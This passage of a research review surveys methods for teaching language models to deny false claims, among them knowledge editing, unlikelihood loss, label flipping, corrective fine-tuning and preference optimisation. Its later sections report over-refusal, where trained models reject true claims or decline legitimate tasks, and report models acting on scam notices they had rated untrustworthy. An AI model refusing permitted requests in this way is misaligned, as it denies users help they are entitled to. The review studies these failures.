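That conclusion goes too far. An unedited model still has all its original knowledge, so it should correct a false statement at the start of its answer. Li and colleagues defend the comparison by citing Liu and colleagues' finding that edits rely on shortcuts and leave the old knowledge in place, but a comparison that assumes the shortcut explanation can't also be evidence for it. The difference between the two rates even suggests that edits do more than change the first few words. If edits changed only those words, edited Qwen models should have contradicted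 themselves about as often as the unedited one, but with MEMIT or AlphaEdit they did so around 30 per cent of the time.

The result matters for denials because the old claim can evidently survive an edit and return later in the same answer. A model edited to say "not English" might begin correctly and then describe Darrieux's English-speaking childhood, which a test that stops after the first few words would miss. Li and colleagues' models could fluently deny a claim that conflicted with something learned in their original training, so the failure isn't a general inability to deny things.

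Li and colleagues develop editing methods, and they treat Liu and colleagues' criticism as a reason to change the approach. The forced contradictions fell from 95.6 to 6.6 per cent when the prompt included an invented news article explaining how the fact had changed, so they trained models to give the same answers without seeing the article. In the two-step tests, this reduced self-refutation to 6.5 per cent in Llama and 5.8 per cent in Qwen. The same training without the explanation gave rates of 22.7 and 54.4 per cent. All of these edits replaced one answer with another, so they don't show whether explaining why a claim is false would help a model deny it when there is no new answer to give.

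## Which kinds of training do teach a model to deny a claim?

A model trained on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" can still answer "English" when the prompt has no "not", and a model edited on that sentence often does. A more direct approach is to penalise the model for producing the affirmative version, or to train it to answer "false" or "no" when asked about the claim. The second method comes closest to teaching a denial, but it may not change the model's answers to other kinds of questions. If all the claims in training are false ones to reject, the model may also start rejecting true claims.

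### Penalising the wrong word

The ordinary training penalty, −log p, falls as a word becomes more likely. Unlikelihood loss rises instead:

−log(1 − p)

If a model gives "English" a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 1.61, and at 0.1 it is about 0.11. Training lowers the model's score for the word in proportion to that probability, so it reduces the score of a likely wrong answer a lot and that of an unlikely one very little. The loss doesn't specify a replacement. The scores of all the other words rise, and those of words that were already likely rise most.

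Applying this loss to "English" after "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" would penalise the affirmative statement, which training on the negated statement never does. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) used it instead to improve how BERT handles "not" in general. They took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them automatically, and gave BERT each original followed by its negated version with a word missing, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational …". If the first sentence is true, "soul" would make the second one false, so they penalised "soul". To preserve what BERT already knew, they also trained it to match its original predictions on affirmative sentences.

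The table shows the results on T-REx, the part of LAMA based on facts from Wikidata, in per cent.

| Extra training | Wrong word on negated queries | Right word on ordinary queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.42 | 29.10 |
| Matching the original predictions only | 21.77 | 29.28 |
| Unlikelihood loss, original sentence shown | 11.86 | 29.25 |
| Unlikelihood loss, original sentence not shown | 21.54 | 29.54 |

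The loss nearly halved the errors without harming ordinary recall, but only when BERT could see the original sentence. Hosseini and colleagues write that training without that sentence did poorly on both kinds of query, though their figures show no loss of recall. At the same learning rate, the method also failed on BERT-large, where errors rose from 23.0 to 23.5 per cent. A learning rate ten times higher cut errors to 20.9 per cent but lowered recall from 30.8 to 28.4.

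This training can't teach BERT that a particular claim is false, because the input always includes the sentence that determines the answer. BERT learns to avoid a word it has just read when a "not" makes that word wrong, which doesn't require it to store anything about souls. The training objective that Yoon and colleagues devised in 2026 also improves a general skill.

To teach a model to deny that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, one would have to penalise "English" in affirmative prompts about her, in many wordings. Even that would only make "English" unlikely in those prompts, and the model could still answer "yes" to "Is her mother tongue English?" The word that replaces "English" may not be a sensible answer either. After Hosseini and colleagues' training, BERT's top prediction for "Charles Nodier did not die in …" was "vain", and Yoon and colleagues' unlikelihood training had a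 similar problem.

### Flipping the label on a claim

Some of the first studies of knowledge editing changed whether a model judged a claim true or false, rather than the words it generated. They used models fine-tuned on FEVER, a collection of more than 100,000 claims labelled true or false. For example, "The Lion belongs to the genus Vulpes" is false because Vulpes is a genus of foxes.

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to edit a BERT fact-checker. KnowledgeEditor takes a claim, BERT's label for it and the desired label, and predicts a change to BERT's weights. They trained it to flip the label while keeping BERT's predictions on other claims almost the same. The table compares KnowledgeEditor with fine-tuning BERT on the single claim, with results in per cent.

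| Method | Flips the label | Flips it for rewordings too | Keeps other labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100 | 95.6 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning the first layer | 100 | 42.2 | 99.4 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on rewordings | 98.5 | 95.3 | 98.6 |

Fine-tuning always flipped the claim's label, but it either changed many other labels or failed to flip the label for most rewordings of the claim. KnowledgeEditor largely avoided this trade-off once its training included rewordings.

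Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that MEND, another learned editor, succeeded on more than 99 per cent of FEVER edits with almost no loss of accuracy on other claims. But they chose the new labels at random, so about half the edits asked for the label the model already gave. A method that did nothing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the 76 per cent they report for fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks.

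Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested the harder task of correcting up to ten wrong labels in a row, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected a single FEVER label every time and kept 98.8 per cent of the others. After ten corrections in a row, it had fixed 92.8 per cent of the wrong labels and kept 91.9 per cent of the others. A learned editor trained to make one correction at a time had by then kept only 39.9 per cent and, because there were only two labels, reversed the rest.

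Averages can also hide a few very damaging edits. For each of the most disruptive 5 per cent of FEVER claims, flipping its label made at least 211 correct labels wrong, out of 10,444 claims.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to other claims. A model corrected to accept "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "A viper has a brain". The corrected models judged such implied claims correctly 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the method. But these corrections all changed the model's answer from "false" to "true". A denial has to spread in the other direction, so a model that rejects "A viper has a brain" should also reject "A viper is a vertebrate". Even before any corrections, the models did this only 16.5 per cent of the time. Teaching a model that a claim is false would therefore probably not make it reject the other claims that this rules out.

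### Editing judgments in GPT-2

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) edited true-or-false verdicts in GPT-2, which can write free text, unlike BERT. The models judged whether simple statements were plausible, such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Furnishings make noise" (false). Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL did little better than chance, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on the task and then edited its mistakes.

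Their method, MEMIT-CSK (for "commonsense knowledge"), changes MEMIT so that it can take the key from the last token of the subject, the verb or the object, and searches more widely for the best layers to edit. The edit target is "True" or "False", which suits denials better than ordinary MEMIT, where the edit target for a negated statement is the word the model should avoid. A key taken from the object could also reflect a "not" earlier in the statement, which the subject key usually can't. This second advantage is an inference, since Gupta and colleagues didn't study negated statements.

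They tested the method on two collections of statements. On PEP3k, the best edits used the verb. They corrected 88.3 per cent of GPT-2 XL's mistakes and made 7.0 per cent of its correct judgments wrong, raising its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 76.5 to 91.9. On 20Q, the best edits used the object and raised the score from 75.8 to 88.1. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of passes corrected 98.9 per cent of the mistakes on PEP3k but made 55.3 per cent of the correct judgments wrong, so the score fell to 56.9. Stopping the fine-tuning at the best moment turned fewer correct judgments wrong, but corrected only about half of the mistakes.

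Gupta and colleagues built a probe set of related statements, written by GPT-3, to test how far the edits spread. The set for "Soil absorbs oil" includes close variants that should get the same verdict ("Dirt absorbs oil"), paraphrases ("Ground takes in oil"), steps in an explanation ("Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil") and neighbours whose verdict should not change ("Soil absorbs fire"). The table gives GPT-2 XL's results on PEP3k, in per cent.

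| Statements | Before | After verb edits | After fixed-length fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited statements: right | 0 | 87.9 | 99.6 |
| Close variants: right | 22.6 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| Paraphrases: right | 33.6 | 37.4 | 68.7 |
| Explanations: right | 31.1 | 31.1 | 62.3 |
| Neighbours: verdict unchanged | 100 | 58.2 | 25.9 |

The verb edits changed the verdict on about four in ten neighbours but hardly changed the scores on paraphrases and explanations. The new verdict seems to have depended more on the wording than on the meaning. Poor paraphrases may explain part of this result. GPT-3 reworded a statement that a tree kicks a ball as "Tree was used to propel a ball", for example. Fine-tuning did better on explanations, but the right answer there is always "True", so a general shift towards answering "True" would also raise that score. On 20Q, the object edits left 84.3 per cent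 of neighbours unchanged and raised the score on paraphrases from 33.7 to 47.9 per cent, but again hardly improved the score on explanations.

### Does a new label change the answer?

None of these studies shows whether a model that has learned to label a claim false also stops asserting it. The FEVER models could only output labels. De Cao and colleagues also edited free-form answers, but in a separate model. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-2, which can generate text, but scored only its choice between "True" and "False".

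The label may not carry over. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 150 invented facts, using ten rewordings of each fact and no questions. They then asked the models open questions and had them judge right and wrong answers. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their accuracy on open questions collapsed, while their judgments held up better. If models learn and lose the two abilities separately, training one may leave the other partly unchanged.

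A model's verdict on a claim doesn't reliably determine how it acts either. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices, such as fake payment requests, and asked how credible each one was. They then gave the models tools and a user's request to act on the notice. The models carried out the harmful action for 27 to 99 per cent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. The models had not been trained on particular claims, and the user had asked for the action. Even so, the result suggests that asking for a verdict isn't enough to test a trained denial.

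### Teaching the right answer instead

When the true answer is known, a developer can teach it and hope that the model rejects the old one. Davidson and colleagues tested this by taking models that had learned an invented fact and training them on the same sentences with a new answer. The models' free answers switched almost completely to the new one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, the models answered yes for both the old and the new. Similarly, a model taught that Darrieux's mother tongue is French might answer "French" and still agree that it is English.

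Davidson and colleagues point out that the training text never included a statement that the old answer was wrong. But accepting both answers isn't always a contradiction. One of their invented facts names a cure for a disease, and a disease can have two cures. They also found a milder version of the pattern in Gemini 3 and GPT 5.4 models, using the weekly Billboard music chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten, but they may simply have confused nearby dates.

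Models also sometimes give the old answer when they answer freely. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave the outdated answer to reworded prompts after a single update. On CounterFact, the rate was 9.8 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning and 8.6 per cent after MEMIT. The study's own method, CoRSA, reduced it to 1.3 per cent. These figures cover only free answers, so they could miss the kind of agreement that Davidson and colleagues found.

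A new fact can displace an old one from a model's answers without erasing it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another and looked at the facts it could no longer use to answer any test question. When training had repeated the same statements, the log-probability of a sentence expressing a forgotten fact kept about 69 per cent of the increase it had gained from training. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact.

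One remedy would be to teach the model the right answer first, then train it to judge whether claims are true or false. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support, though it tested how well models judge which questions they can answer, not which claims are false. Fine-tuning on new facts made all seven models answer more questions correctly, but it made six of them worse at this judgment. Training the judgment afterwards could restore it while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. This again suggests that a model's judgments don't automatically update when it learns new facts.

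### Questions and answers that deny the claim

Training on questions and answers can also teach verdicts directly. In the largest test of this discussed here, Raza and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of corrected false claims and truthful answers. They also varied the share of false claims. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, in per cent. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

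| Share of false claims | Rejects new false claims | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.5 | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| 5 | 79.0 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 83.5 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| 20 | 85.0 | 56.8 | 55.2 |

Most of the gain came from the first 5 per cent, and larger shares began to reduce general ability. The effect also extended to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 per cent of new false claims about health, 68.5 per cent of those about science and 61.8 per cent of those about politics.

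That spread could mean that the model has learned patterns typical of misinformation, as Raza and colleagues believe, or that it has learned to reject claims in general. The second explanation is possible because the truthful examples in the training data were ordinary questions from a reading test, not true claims for the model to accept. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model might start refusing legitimate queries, and leave the problem to future work.

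An experiment with prompts shows why a model should be tested on true claims as well as false ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions that rested on a false assumption and 120 that didn't. With an ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of the false assumptions. When told to challenge them, it objected to 74 per cent of the questions with false assumptions, but also to 57 per cent of the others. It wrongly stated, for example, that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Using a probe to choose which questions got the instruction lowered these figures to 42 and 14 per cent, a result that would look worse than the first if only the false assumptions were tested.

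Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the requested action. The models then carried out fewer harmful actions in response to real scams that were not in the training data. Even with this balanced training set, they also completed fewer legitimate tasks, by an amount that depended on the model. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't first ask for a credibility rating, and in Llama-3.1-8B it then varied from one training run to the next. The experiment taught general caution, though, rather than the denial of particular claims.

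### Preferring the denial

Preference training shows a model two responses to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. For Darrieux, the prompt could be "Is her mother tongue English?", with "No" as the better response and "Yes" as the worse one. It therefore rewards the denial and penalises the assertion in the same step. A common version, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss

−log σ(β[log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − log(π(w)/π₀(w))])

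where b is the better response and w the worse one, π and π₀ are the probabilities from the model in training and the original model, β sets the strength, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose β is 1, and training lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.80 to 0.08 and of "No" from 0.10 to 0.05. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the model is now less likely to say "No". Most of the probability has moved to responses that were not part of the training.

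Yoon and colleagues' preference training, like their unlikelihood training, produced many answers of the wrong kind. Raza and colleagues object that raters in preference training also reward qualities such as helpfulness, which dilutes the signal about truth. This objection applies more to general preference data than to pairs written about a single claim, and they didn't train a model on preferences for comparison.

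Preference pairs about a single claim can still teach the model to answer "No" to everything if "No" is always the better response. The training set should therefore include the kinds of control question that a good test uses, where "Yes" is right, such as "Is her mother tongue French?" and "Is it true that her mother tongue is not English?" Adding an ordinary next-word prediction loss on the better response would stop the model from lowering the probability of both responses.
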